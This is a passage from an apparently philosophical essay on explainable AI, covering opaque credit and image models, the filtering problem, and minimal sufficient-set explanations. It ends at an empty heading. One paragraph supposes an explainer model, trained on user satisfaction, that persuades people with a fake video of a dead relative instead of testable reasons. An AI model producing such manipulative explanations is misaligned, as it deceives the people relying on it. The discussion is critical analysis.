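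It is difficult to tell which models are experts. Patients trust oncologists because medical boards examine them and can take away their licences, and board members can follow an oncologist's reasoning. Nobody can follow an opaque model's reasoning in the same way. Ross admits that certification is the hardest part of the analogy to carry over, because the institutions that certify human experts earned their authority over a long history and AI has a short one. She tentatively suggests counting time in "epochs" instead of years. An epoch is one pass of the training algorithm through the training data, and a network may go through many. This doesn't work, because a thousand passes through the same data provide no new evidence about how well the model performs in the world.

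Her other suggestion is better. Developers could build several opaque models with different architectures, train them on different data, and see whether they agree, just as a patient might get a second and third opinion. Agreement would be evidence that the models are right, provided the datasets don't share a flaw. If every hospital in the country labels its portable X-ray machines, for example, five independent networks could all learn to rely on those labels.

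In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that people with good character, trained judgment and a basic knowledge of what a system does can use it responsibly without understanding how it works. In one of their examples, an opaque system tells security staff that somebody is a threat. A member of staff looks at the video, sees that the person is unarmed, and does nothing. This works because she can check the system's answer. Wood and Rebera recognise that the same system is far more dangerous inside a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. A bank employee looking at the number 550 is also worse off than the security staff, because the employee can't check whether Lucie would have repaid.

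### Vague requirements

Another objection, made by the philosopher Maya Krishnan, is that "interpretability" is too unclear to be a requirement at all. Usage in the literature supports this. Freyer and colleagues found that authors use "explainability", "transparency", "understandability", "interpretability" and "contestability" as synonyms in some disciplines and with separate meanings in others. *Designing for Complementarity* (2024) lists the same complaint among the objections to relying on explainability to build trust in medical AI.

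A law that said only "AI must be interpretable" would be nearly useless, but lawmakers could make the vague word precise enough by filling in the details that Freyer and colleagues identify. They define explainability as the ability of some *explainer* to give some *recipient* an explanation of some *thing* at some *level of detail*. The rule "The bank must tell each refused applicant which facts in her file, if different, would have changed the result" specifies all four. People can disagree about whether that is the right requirement, but a court could tell whether the bank had met it.

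The alternatives aren't much clearer. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* described the signs of reliability used in an earlier version of computational reliabilism as "still quite unclear". Durán has since sorted them into three types: technical performance, scientific practice and the social process by which researchers come to accept a method, but a hospital manager would still have to decide how much of each is enough.

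### Robbins's dilemma

The philosopher Scott Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the demand for explainable AI is misdirected because only some of the things AI does need explaining. He compares AI to children. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why, so he thinks it would be silly to require children to be explainable. One of his examples of AI that is harmless without explanations is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins says that the software can't do harm, since the operator might have missed the same cases anyway. However, he mentions a colleague's worry that operators may stop suspecting a cardiac arrest when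 the software doesn't report one.

For decisions that do need explaining, such as refusing a loan, he offers a dilemma:

1. Someone must be able to check that the bank didn't refuse the loan for a bad reason, so the model has to come with an explanation.
2. To check the explanation, that person must already know which considerations are acceptable.
3. Anyone who knows the acceptable considerations can write them into an ordinary program.
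4. The ordinary program makes the decision by rules that people can read, so the bank doesn't need machine learning.

Robbins therefore accepts opaque models only for decisions that need no explanation, and thinks machine learning is the wrong tool for the rest. His argument is hard to use in defense of SmartCredit because, although he thinks explainable AI is a mistake, he would also forbid the bank to use an opaque model for mortgages. In practice his position is close to that of Rudin, who wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

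The dilemma is flawed because steps 2 and 3 require different lists. Robbins imagines a model that rejects a loan applicant for being short and living in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. Anyone can see that these are bad reasons without having a theory of good lending. Knowing a few things that should never count is often enough to reject an explanation. But step 3 requires a complete list of the things that should count, because nobody can write a lending program from a list of things to ignore.

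Even the complete list wouldn't be enough. Robbins gives a low ratio of debt to savings and a high ratio of income to rent as examples of good reasons to lend. A programmer who knows that both matter still doesn't know how much each should count, or what to do with an applicant who does well on one and badly on the other. Past data can help answer that, and fitting the answer to past data is machine learning. The three-line rule list for predicting re-arrest came about this way. Everyone already knew that age and prior offences were relevant, but it took an algorithm to find the cut-offs.

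Robbins could reply that ruling out bad reasons isn't enough. He says that a proper explanation gives all the considerations that contributed to the decision, and only those, so that a person can judge whether they justify it. A short list of forbidden reasons can't do this. It would let a bank refuse Lucie a mortgage because of her French films, a reason that no law forbids but that hardly seems good. He also considers a medical model that relies on a patient's exact eye colour, when nobody knows whether that is a good reason. He advises testing whether eye colour really predicts the disease and, if it does, adding it to an ordinary program. That is sensible for medical research, but it is less useful to a bank that has to answer Lucie this month.

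So the dilemma has some force when a decision must be fully justified by approved reasons, although even then the bank may need data to set the weights. It fails when the aim is to catch clearly unacceptable reasons, such as race. An explanation can then leave out most of what the model did, as long as it includes any forbidden reason that affected the decision.

### Outputs that nobody can check

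In a later paper, *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025), Robbins argues that the usual post hoc explanations of single outputs have no ethical value. He divides outputs into those that people can verify and those they can't. If a model classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can take a biopsy. Once the result is back, nobody needs to know which edge or colour led to that classification, except perhaps researchers looking for new signs of skin cancer.

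This argument is less convincing when the model classifies the mole as harmless. Few doctors will then order a biopsy, so the mistakes that matter most go unchecked. Robbins noted in 2019 that a mole classifier performed badly on patients with dark skin. He regards that as a problem of accuracy, not explanation, and he is right that separate tests on each group of patients would reveal it. But people won't necessarily verify an output just because they can.

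Robbins's main argument is about outputs that nobody can verify. Suppose a model picks someone as the best candidate for a job. Even if she turns out to be excellent, a rejected candidate may have been better. Loan refusals raise a similar problem, since a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. In these cases, he says, people need to evaluate the considerations behind the choice. A post hoc explanation is only a guess at those considerations, produced by a second opaque process. He compares this to asking an outside committee to work out why a hiring committee chose someone, without letting the two committees speak to each other. He also compares it to a translation from German. Someone who knows no German can't tell whether the translation is good, and nobody knows the "language" of the network.

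The comparisons leave out the bank's ability to test an explanation. If the proposed explanation for Lucie's low score is her address, the bank can check by rerunning SmartCredit with a different address, however opaque the method that suggested the test.

Robbins's argument is stronger for reasons that nobody thinks to test for. A model that never receives anyone's race may infer it from some combination of name, address and shopping habits, and nobody may think of testing that combination. An explanation can therefore help to show that a model used a bad reason, but it usually can't show that the model used none. This is a serious limit for a bank that wants to prove its innocence, but much less serious for a wronged applicant who needs only one example, so "no ethical value" is too strong.

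### Opinion in medical ethics

To find out how specialists in medical ethics divide on whether medical decision-support software must be explainable, Freyer and colleagues searched three databases for peer-reviewed papers from 2016 to 2024 that took an explicit position. Out of 1,662 results, 44 qualified. Of these, 27 argued against a general requirement and 17 argued for one.

Few of the 27 papers in that majority seem to argue that a hospital should simply trust opaque AI. Ten argue that the need for explanation depends on the context, such as how risky the decision is or whether patients have any alternative. Most of the other 17 call for something else in place of explanation, such as statistical validation or openness about the training data and known biases.

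The review also shows that people can draw opposite conclusions from the same criticism. Several authors on each side think post hoc explanations are unreliable and create false confidence. Some infer that hospitals should stop asking for explanations, and others that they should use only inherently interpretable models. Freyer and colleagues place Hatherley and colleagues in the second group, although *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* takes a milder position. Counts like these depend on how the reviewers read each paper, and they measure how many papers philosophers have published, not how good the arguments are.

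### Too complex to explain

The second claim, that explanations can't be obtained, starts from the fact that programmers turn to machine learning when they can't write the rules themselves. On this view, the most useful models are hard to explain because machine learning suits problems whose solutions are too complicated to put into words. Robbins relies on this idea in his 2025 paper, where he says that any explanation in human terms can only translate patterns that people have no words for.

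Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, also argues that explanations must lose more and more detail as models grow, and that explainability may never catch up. Too much information overwhelms people, which limits how much an explanation can contain, but models have no such limit. Suppose that Lucie can take in 100 facts. An explanation of SmartCredit then has one fact for every 1,500 connections, while an explanation of a model with 150 billion connections has one for every 1.5 billion. Wood and Rebera go further and describe virtually all models trained on large datasets as opaque in principle as well as in practice, mainly because training sets part of the program without anyone necessarily knowing what it has learned. This shows that people often don't know what a model has learned, but not that they couldn't find out.

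Sarkar is not very worried that AI models may become too complex to explain. Astronomers made good predictions for centuries with a theory that put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so a model can be useful before anyone has explained it properly, and even if it is wrong. Most uses of AI are also mundane, and explanations cost money to compute. People already manage with very incomplete explanations of each other. An employee who says "my bus was cancelled and I had to walk" has explained why she is late without describing what happened in her brain.

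The argument from the purpose of machine learning has a gap, because a rule can be hard to find but easy to state. Nobody had written down the three-line rule list for re-arrest before CORELS found it, and anyone can read it now. Some problems may suit machine learning because the search is long, even though the answer is short. Recognising cats is probably not one of them, but we can't tell whether a problem has a short answer just from programmers' failure to solve it by hand.

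Sarkar's argument about size also needs care, as one of his own examples shows. Engineers describe the flow of water with equations that ignore individual molecules. A bigger tank contains more molecules, so the equations leave out more, but they are no less accurate. They work because, for most purposes, the differences between molecules average out. Nobody has shown which of SmartCredit's 150,000 connections an explanation of Lucie's score could leave out in the same way.

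## What the filtering problem is

A filter is a rule for choosing which parts of the complete trace an explanation keeps. The filtering problem is to find a filter that makes the explanation short enough to understand without making it false or misleading. An engineer who describes flowing water without mentioning molecules knows why the omission is harmless, but someone who explains a learned model has to leave out just as much, usually without knowing which omissions are harmless.

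People who work on explainable AI know this difficulty well, but "the filtering problem" isn't an established name for it among them. Mathematicians use the term for estimating the state of a system from noisy measurements, as a satnav does when it calculates a car's position from imperfect satellite signals.

SmartCredit's input is a list of about 100,000 numbers, and there are about 8 × 10²² ways to pick five of them to show an applicant, which is far too many to try. Every selection would be an accurate extract from her file, but almost none would help her understand her score.

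### The horse classifier and the watermark

In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported on a classifier that had learned to recognise horses and other everyday things from a public collection of photographs. It did well on the test pictures. To see what it was using, they applied a method that divides the classifier's score for a picture among the pixels, and they displayed the shares as a heatmap. On some of the horse pictures, the hottest area was in a bottom corner, away from the horse, over a small line of text that credited the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this watermark. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the watermark from a picture, and it labelled a car a horse when they pasted the watermark onto a picture of the car.

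Suppose the developers had used a different filter, one that treated corners and captions as clutter and reported the three parts of the *animal* that raised the score most. For a picture with the watermark, it might have printed "ears, mane, forelegs". Each of these may have raised the score a little, so the list could be accurate. But anyone who read it would conclude that the classifier recognises horses by their shape. Users asked to rate the two explanations would probably prefer the list to a heatmap of a corner, and so would help to hide the fault.

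The heatmap exposed the fault because the method behind it contains no information about what horses look like. It keeps the pixels with the largest shares of the score, wherever they are. The fault was also easy to see, since the watermark stays in one place and people can read it. If the horse pictures had come from a camera that gave everything a slight yellow tint, the heatmap would probably have spread the score over the whole picture, and nobody would have known how to interpret it. Finding the fault also depended on looking at the right pictures, since a person who checks five horse pictures at random has about one chance in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) of seeing none with a watermark.

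Four-fifths of the horse pictures in this case had no watermark, and the classifier must have recognised many of them, because it could not have scored as well as it did otherwise. The usual summary, that it recognised horses by a watermark, is therefore incomplete.

### The argument in steps

The horse case suggests a general argument, which seems to show that no filter can be trusted:

1. The complete trace is faithful, but people can't use it.
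2. An explanation that people can use has to omit nearly all of the trace.
3. Some omissions mislead.
4. So whoever explains the model needs a rule for what to omit.
5. If people choose the rule, it may keep only what they already expected to find.
6. If a second learned model chooses, someone has to explain that model too.

Nobody can use the complete trace of a large model by reading it, but engineers can use it by changing an input, running the model again and comparing the results. Each experiment yields a short statement, such as "without the watermark, the answer changes", and someone still has to decide which experiments to run and which results to report.

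An explanation must omit nearly everything because human attention is limited, and some researchers build this omission into their definitions. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) defines an explanation as a tool to help people understand certain aspects of a model, and adds that it need not capture the model's full behaviour. A calculation occasionally has a shortcut that loses nothing that matters. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, but the formula 1,000 × 1,001 ÷ 2 gives the same total, 500,500. If SmartCredit's calculation had a shortcut like that, the bank could print it on the refusal letter. However, training does not guarantee that one exists, and the bank might not find it if it did.

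The coloured-block classifier shows that omissions can mislead. It gives a blue box a 1. The explanation "It got a 1 because it is a box" mentions a fact that the classifier uses, but anyone who relied on it would expect red boxes to get a 1 too, and they get a 0. Here, an explanation misleads if someone who believes it and reasons sensibly from it ends up with false beliefs about the model.

Whether an omission misleads also depends on what the person wants to know. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least 600 points, and every applicant starts with 650. One man gains 50 for his income and loses 40 for late payments and 110 for moving house often, which leaves him with 550. If he asks whether his late payments counted against him, "yes, by 40 points" is a complete answer. If he asks why he didn't get the loan, the same answer will mislead him, because paying on time would have brought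 him only to 590, while staying at one address would have brought him to 660.

*Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (Vlases and Morrison, 2026) makes a similar point more formally. It describes a person's uncertainty in terms of the model's input, its output, and the gap in the person's understanding. Two people can ask the same question about the same output but have different gaps, because one wants to change the result and the other wants to learn about the subject. The "selection problem" is choosing the right explanation technique, such as a heatmap or a set of similar past cases. A user who rightly asks for a list of important features still depends on a filter, meaning somebody's rule for which features go on the list.

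Automated explanations need a rule for what to leave out. A good teacher decides this case by case and probably couldn't state a rule, but a bank that refuses thousands of people a month will explain its refusals with software, and software applies some procedure whether or not anyone has thought about it. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the assumptions inside different explanation methods are "not harmless" and affect whether the resulting explanations are valid in a given field.

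### When people choose the filter

The forum post *machine learning could be fundamentally unexplainable* describes a thought experiment about how people's expectations could distort an explanation. Two protein clusters show up in microscope images of cancerous cells. Cluster A identifies cancer with a score of 0.99 and cluster B with a score of 0.989, where guessing scores 0.5. B looks big, black and ugly, while A looks harmless even to the most skilled oncologist. Many people would find a model that relies on B more reasonable, although A predicts cancer slightly better.

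In this example, A and B appear together in all but about one in a million of the cancers that the model correctly detects. A filter that selects sensible-looking features could therefore cite B for almost every patient, even if the model used only A, and no ordinary patient's result would reveal the mistake. One reader commented on the post that a model relying on A is perfectly explainable, and that some people just dislike the explanation. That seems right, but those people can't come to accept the explanation if the filter hides A from them.

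People's vocabulary can restrict a filter as much as their prejudices do. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system data such as medical records, weather patterns, court rulings and traffic data. It finds a crucial factor and points to examples of it: some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor could be a disease that has no name yet. It could also fit none of our categories, so that people would struggle even to say what kind of thing it was. A filter that reported only in existing words would have to leave out the main cause or replace it with something similar.

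Cappelen and Dever suggest two responses. People could look for the closest ideas of their own, in the way that a description of a painting conveys part of what is in it. Or they could learn the new category, perhaps from examples, and invent a word for it. Cappelen and Dever call much of this exploratory and don't claim that existing classifiers contain such categories. They think that systems built to sort ducks from geese, or good borrowers from bad, need outputs with familiar meanings to be useful. But SmartCredit could reach a familiar kind of output through combinations that nobody has a word for.

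The argument implies only that people *may* choose a rule that keeps what they expected. They can avoid this by choosing a rule without choosing the features. "Keep whatever changes the answer when you remove it" is a rule that people can write down and read, and its results can still surprise them. Lapuschkin and colleagues didn't have to suspect the watermark to find it. People still have to decide what the rule applies to, such as single pixels, patches of an image, words or columns of a table, and they may miss a fault that doesn't line up with those units.

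### Whether the regress can stop

If people don't trust themselves to choose, they can leave the choice to software. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes explanation after training as involving two systems, the AI system and an algorithm that generates explanations of it. Often that algorithm is an ordinary program, and its programmers can say exactly what it does. The regress begins only when the algorithm is also a learned model that nobody can understand.

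Vlases and Morrison propose a design of this kind. A user types a question in everyday language, and a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash in their example from medical imaging) chooses which explanation technique to run. Vlases and Morrison leave testing whether this helps anyone to later studies. A doctor who wondered why she got a heatmap of a scan rather than a set of similar scans would need an explanation of Gemini's choice, and Gemini is likely to be harder to explain than the image classifier she first asked about. A third model could explain Gemini's choice, but that model would also need to be explained.

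A regress is vicious if nobody can finish one stage without first finishing the next. This one often isn't, because people can check many explanations without knowing where they came from. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 and 97 do, whether a mathematician or a neural network suggested them. The explanation "The watermark is why this picture counts as a horse" is just as easy to check, by removing the watermark. Developers can therefore use an opaque system to search for explanations, as long as they have a simple procedure for checking what it finds.

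*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, similarly treats finding explanations as a search problem, which it argues becomes well-posed if researchers formally define "explanation". The centre thinks there is a plausible argument that the search is feasible, but names it as a natural candidate for the main technical risk in its plan.

Checking that an explanation has left out nothing important is much harder. One experiment can show that the watermark matters in a picture, but showing that *only* the watermark matters would require considering every possible change to the rest of the picture. If the rest consisted of just 100 yes-or-no features, there would be about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations to try. Computer scientists have defined filters with this kind of guarantee, and they can sometimes prove the guarantee without trying every combination.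 But *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) warns that even the smallest explanation that meets such a definition may have too many features for people to understand.

So people can often stop the regress for the facts that an explanation includes, but for the facts it omits, they need either a proof or trust in the system that chose what to leave out. The six-step argument is too pessimistic about finding a particular fault in a model, but roughly right about getting assurance that there are no others.

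An explanation can't be checked if it contains nothing to test. In the forum post's example, people ask an AI why a vaccine is safe. The AI could write 1,000 pages on statistics, human biology and the history of scepticism, or it could make a fake video in which the listener's dead mother and the local priest recommend the vaccine. The post's author thinks the pages are the better "explanation", but also that nearly everyone who trusts vaccines does so for reasons more like the video. An explainer trained on users' satisfaction would probably keep whatever satisfied them. Users could not discover this from the explanations, which would satisfy them either way.

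### Opacity, accuracy and content filters

The filtering problem is different from opacity, though the two are easy to confuse because opacity usually prompts people to ask for an explanation. Søgaard traced opacity to size, but knowing that doesn't tell anyone what to leave out of an explanation. A model can also have one problem without the other. A decision tree with 20 simple questions isn't opaque, but a bank that uses it still has to decide which of an applicant's 20 answers to mention in a letter. An opaque film recommender raises no filtering problem in practice if nobody wants to know why it recommended a film.

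The supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which DARPA's chart illustrated, matters when developers are choosing a model. They may ask how many more mistakes they would make with a short list of rules than with a network. Filtering comes after that choice and doesn't change the model's answers, but the choice affects how much filtering is necessary. If Rudin is right about credit data, a bank can use a model whose full calculation fits on a page, and would then have little to filter.

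AI companies also use filters to decide whether a text is safe to release, so that their models don't give out harmful material such as instructions for making weapons. A filter for explanations instead selects facts about a computation, and the facts it selects can mislead readers even when they are safe to publish.

### Whether leaving things out makes an explanation false

Critics often call post hoc explanations, which are produced after a model is trained, "rationalisations". When people rationalise, they decide on a hunch and think of respectable reasons afterwards. Critics object that post hoc methods do something similar for models. These methods build a second, simpler system whose outputs approximate the original's, then explain how the simpler system works. Because the original works differently, the explanation gives reasons that look good but aren't the real ones. Rudin raised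 this kind of objection to ProPublica's model of COMPAS, and Babic and Cohen raise it against post hoc explanation in general.

The objection conflates leaving out facts with stating falsehoods. "The watermark raised the score" is true even if many other things also influenced the score. It misleads only people who assume that nothing else raised it. "The classifier adds up points for the mane, the ears and the legs" is false if the classifier does no such thing, and adding more detail of the same sort won't make it true. An explanation that is merely incomplete can therefore avoid being a rationalisation if it is presented as incomplete. For example, "These were two of many factors, and changing either would have changed the result" is honest, provided that someone has tested it.

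The philosopher Will Fleisher has a more ambitious reply, which is that even false descriptions of a model can be legitimate because scientists use false descriptions all the time. Physicists can explain why a sealed can bursts in a fire with the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here *P* is the pressure of the gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of gas, *R* a constant and *T* the temperature above absolute zero. The can fixes *V* and *n*, so if *T* doubles, *P* must double too. The usual derivation of the law treats molecules as points that take up no room and don't attract one another, which is false of every real gas. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. They help people understand a pattern by removing details that make little difference to it. Fleisher regards the simpler system in a post hoc method as an idealised model of the original. On his view, working differently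 from the original doesn't discredit the simpler system, just as ignoring the size of real molecules doesn't discredit the gas law.

This is a good answer to the objection, but physicists know much more about their idealisation than developers usually know about theirs. Physicists have measured how far real gases depart from the law. The error is tiny for air at ordinary temperatures and pressures and large for a gas that is about to condense, and they have better equations for when it matters. A developer who fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one photograph seldom knows how far from that photograph the model still fits. A simple model of the horse classifier that ignored the corners of the pictures might have been a harmless idealisation for four horse pictures in five and completely wrong about the fifth.

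A bank's explanation also has to be right about a single applicant, unlike the gas law, which doesn't have to be right about any single molecule. Fleisher's defence is therefore most convincing for global explanations, where the aim is to understand a general pattern. It shows that an explanation can depart from the truth and still be good, but knowing which departures are safe for a particular model still requires solving the filtering problem.

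In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli accepts much of the critics' description of the field. He agrees that it has put interpretability ahead of completeness, and even ahead of realism, so that many of its explanations have no fuller and more faithful explanation behind them. But unlike the critics, he thinks this is broadly the right way to deal with networks that nobody can follow. Zerilli and colleagues have also accused critics of algorithms of holding them to an unrealistic standard.

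Sarkar's example of an employee who says she was late because her bus was cancelled gives Zerilli's view some support, since the employee can explain herself without knowing anything about her brain. If explanations required a faithful account of the underlying process, nobody could explain anything they did.

Her explanation is comforting, but it also lets us predict that she would have been on time if the bus had run, and people have been testing predictions like that on each other all their lives. Nobody has comparable experience with SmartCredit. Giving up completeness also does much less harm than giving up realism. An applicant doesn't need to hear about all 100,000 numbers in her file. But if the explanation isn't realistic, she may spend her appeal arguing against a reason that the model never used, and European judges have asked for the principles "actually applied" to her data.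 An unrealistic explanation is less of a problem for an engineer, who can treat it as a hint and test it before she changes anything. Zerilli's position therefore seems reasonable for completeness, but for realism only when the person who gets the explanation can check it.

### Whether the trace is already an explanation

Some philosophers would say that Lucie's bank explained her score when it gave her the complete trace. Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher take four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science and argue that, on each one, an explanation is still an explanation when it is made more complex. On one of the oldest accounts, people explain an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. An astronomer can explain an eclipse this way, from the laws of motion and the earlier positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon.

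The complete trace seems to have the same form. The network's fixed weights and functions serve as the laws, the applicant's file supplies the particular facts, and the score follows from them. With ten times as many layers, the deduction would be longer but still a deduction. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher conclude that neural networks are, in one sense, already explainable.

They distinguish explaining from interpreting, which means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. An interpretation can be total or partial, and it can preserve the structure of the original explanation or only approximate it. A partial interpretation leaves things out, and an approximate one may also get things wrong. These terms can therefore describe both of the faults that the rationalisation objection conflates.

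Andrés Páez answers that their thesis about complexity is trivial if "explanation" means only a derivation of the right form, since nobody doubted that a long derivation is still a derivation, and false if an explanation is supposed to make someone understand, since a derivation can be too long to understand. Páez also denies that the four accounts apply to deep neural networks in the way they apply to natural phenomena. He thinks the goals of explainable AI have little to do with scientific explanation, and that "understandable AI" would be a better name for the field.

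A case from mathematics supports him. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Mathematicians accept the theorem, but many complained that the proof doesn't show *why* four colours are enough. They evidently wanted something from an explanation that a valid deduction doesn't always provide.

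The comparison is especially close if Buijsman is right in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that machine learning systems are best thought of as mathematical objects, and that we should therefore read explanations of them in non-causal terms. SmartCredit's score would then be more like a theorem than an eclipse, and causal accounts of explanation wouldn't fit it well. Researchers who remove watermarks and rerun classifiers don't have to settle this question, because they can change the input of a mathematical function and recalculate the output whether or not the input "causes" the output.

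Beisbart (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, points out that the meaning of interpretability depends on what explanation and understanding are, so people who disagree about those words unsurprisingly also disagree about whether networks are explainable. Part of the dispute is only about words, but it would still matter to a bank that wanted to call the trace an explanation and offer nothing more. European judges use "explanation" more as Páez does, since they refuse to accept a bare algorithm or a description of every step. On either usage, the filtering problem remains, because someone has to decide what to leave out for Lucie. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher can say that she has an explanation but lacks a good interpretation, while Páez can say that she lacks understanding.

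Páez does offer a way to compare filters, because he measures people's understanding of a system by how successfully they use it. Researchers could give two groups of users explanations from two filters and see which group makes better decisions. But the result would depend heavily on the task, and it could favour a filter like the highlights Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, which improved users' decisions without being faithful. To detect such a filter, the researchers would also have to ask users to predict what the model would do with inputs they hadn't seen, including a car with a watermark in the corner.

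## Choosing the smallest set of features that settles a decision

Some computer scientists propose a filter that keeps as few facts about the input as possible while guaranteeing that the facts it leaves out could not change the classification. This filter is defined precisely enough to prove theorems about, and some of the theorems are discouraging.

### Sufficient sets

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) describes a university admissions classifier that uses four yes/no features of an applicant: whether she has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and has good grades. One student has a yes for all four and is admitted. Her work experience and good grades are a sufficient set, because the classifier admits everyone who has both, whatever their other two answers are.

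In symbols, let *f* be the classifier, *x* the input and *S* a set of features. *S* is sufficient for *x* if

f(y) = f(x) for every input y that has the same values as x on the features in S.

The set of all the features is always sufficient, so the filter also has to ask for a small set. A sufficient set is *minimal* if it stops being sufficient when any one feature is removed, and *minimum* if no sufficient set has fewer features. The admitted student has three minimal sets:

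- work experience and good grades
- first application, exam and good grades
- work experience, first application and exam

Only the first is minimum. Shih and colleagues call minimal sufficient sets "prime-implicant explanations", and many later papers call them "abductive explanations".

A simple program can find a minimal set. It starts with all the features, drops each one in turn, and puts it back if the remaining features no longer settle the answer. If it drops work experience first, it ends up with the second set on the list and can't shorten it, although a shorter set exists. The order in which it tries the features therefore affects the length and content of the explanation.

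This filter would have exposed the horse classifier's fault. Removing the watermark changed the classifier's answer, so any sufficient set for a watermarked picture must include at least part of the watermark. A sensible-looking list such as "ears, mane, forelegs" would not be sufficient.

### Allowing some exceptions

A set that guarantees the answer in every case may be long. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, define a weaker version for yes/no features. They fix the features in *S*, choose the others at random, and ask how often the answer stays the same. *S* is "δ-relevant" if

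P( f(y) = f(x), given that y agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ.

If δ is 1, *S* has to be sufficient. If δ is 0.9, the classifier may give a different answer for up to 10% of the random inputs.

Suppose a bank approves anyone who has at least three of five things: a steady job, savings, a clean payment record, a long-standing address and a guarantor. One applicant has all five. Any three of them ensure approval, but two are not enough, since the other three might be missing. Three things can be chosen from five in 10 ways, so there are 10 equally short explanations for her approval.

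Suppose a coin toss decides whether each feature that the explanation leaves out is present or missing. With two features fixed, the bank refuses only if the other three are all missing, so the probability of approval is 7/8. With one feature fixed, at least two of the other four must be present for approval, which happens in 11 of the 16 possible cases. With nothing fixed, the probability is 1/2. A bank that accepts δ = 0.85 can therefore mention two features instead of three, but it still has 10 pairs to choose from.

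The weaker version can shorten explanations a lot. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested it in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, using decision trees trained on public datasets. In a tree for detecting spam, classifying an email took 8.5 questions on average. Guaranteeing the answer took 7.4 features, but 3.7 were enough for a probability of 95%, and 2.4 for 90%. Relaxing the guarantee helped less in a tree trained on census data. An average path had 10.7 questions, more than a third of which made no difference to the answer. The explanations needed 6.8 features for a guarantee, 6.2 for 95% and 5.6 for 90%.

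Under the weaker version, adding a true fact to an explanation can make it worse. Suppose a lender approves everyone except people who have a debt and no savings. An applicant with a debt and savings gets a loan. If we know only that she applied, the probability of approval is 3/4. If we also learn that she has a debt, it falls to 1/2, and if we then learn that she has savings, it rises to 1. A program that drops one feature at a time can therefore stop too early, because a set that it can't shorten by one feature may still contain a much smaller set that works. This rarely happened in the experiments on decision trees. In the worst result Izza and colleagues report for trees, about 96% of the sets found this way contained no smaller set that worked.

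### Thousands of equally short explanations

If the bank required at least 11 of 21 features, the decision on an applicant who had all 21 would have 352,716 shortest explanations. Each would list 11 features and be true, so the bank couldn't decide which one to print just by looking for the shortest sufficient set.

A dishonest bank could exploit this. Suppose that one of the 21 features is one the bank shouldn't use, such as the applicant's ethnic background. It counts as much as each of the others, but 167,960 of the shortest explanations don't mention it. The bank could print one of those every time without making a false statement. A regulator would do better to ask whether the forbidden feature appears in *any* minimal explanation. Izza and colleagues describe research on this question, which is computationally hard in general but manageable for some kinds of classifier.

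An honest choice can mislead people too. In the admissions example, another student has good grades but no work experience, has applied before and failed the exam. The classifier rejects him, and there are two shortest explanations:

- no work experience, and not a first application
- no work experience, and a failed exam

If the university sends him the second, he may resit the exam, pass, and be rejected again, because he still has no work experience and isn't a first-time applicant. Getting a job would have been enough on its own to change the decision.

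A sufficient set explains why he was rejected, but he needed to know what would have got him in. To change the decision, he has to change at least one feature in *every* minimal sufficient set. Work experience is in both of his, so changing it works. Passing the exam affects only one of them, so he would still be rejected. To work this out he needs the full list of minimal sufficient sets, which may be far too long to read.

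### Parity and vocabulary

Some decisions have no short sufficient set. Suppose a classifier approves applicants who have an odd number of the 21 features. An applicant with all 21 is approved, but removing any one would leave 20 and reverse the decision, so the only sufficient set is all 21. Allowing exceptions doesn't help, because if even one feature is random, the chance of an odd total is exactly 1/2, and a bank that wanted a probability of just 51% would still have to list every feature.

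Yet the explanation "You have an odd number of these features" is short and exact, and the same rule explains every other decision the classifier makes. The sufficient-set filter can't produce this explanation because it selects only from the input features, and "odd" isn't one of them. The classifier for coloured blocks works the same way with two features, so its shortest sufficient set must include both colour and shape.

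A better vocabulary also removes the problem of too many explanations. "You have 21 of these features and needed 11" replaces all 352,716 lists. The applicant learns more from it than from any of the lists, including how far she was from being refused.

The length of the shortest explanation thus depends on the vocabulary available. A useful vocabulary contains only concepts that people can apply without running the classifier. Otherwise, we could define "suitable" as "approved by this classifier" and explain every approval with that one word, but the explanation would be worthless. People can apply "odd" and "at least 11" without the classifier, but nobody knows in advance whether a learned model's decisions can be explained briefly using such concepts.

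### How hard it is to find the smallest set

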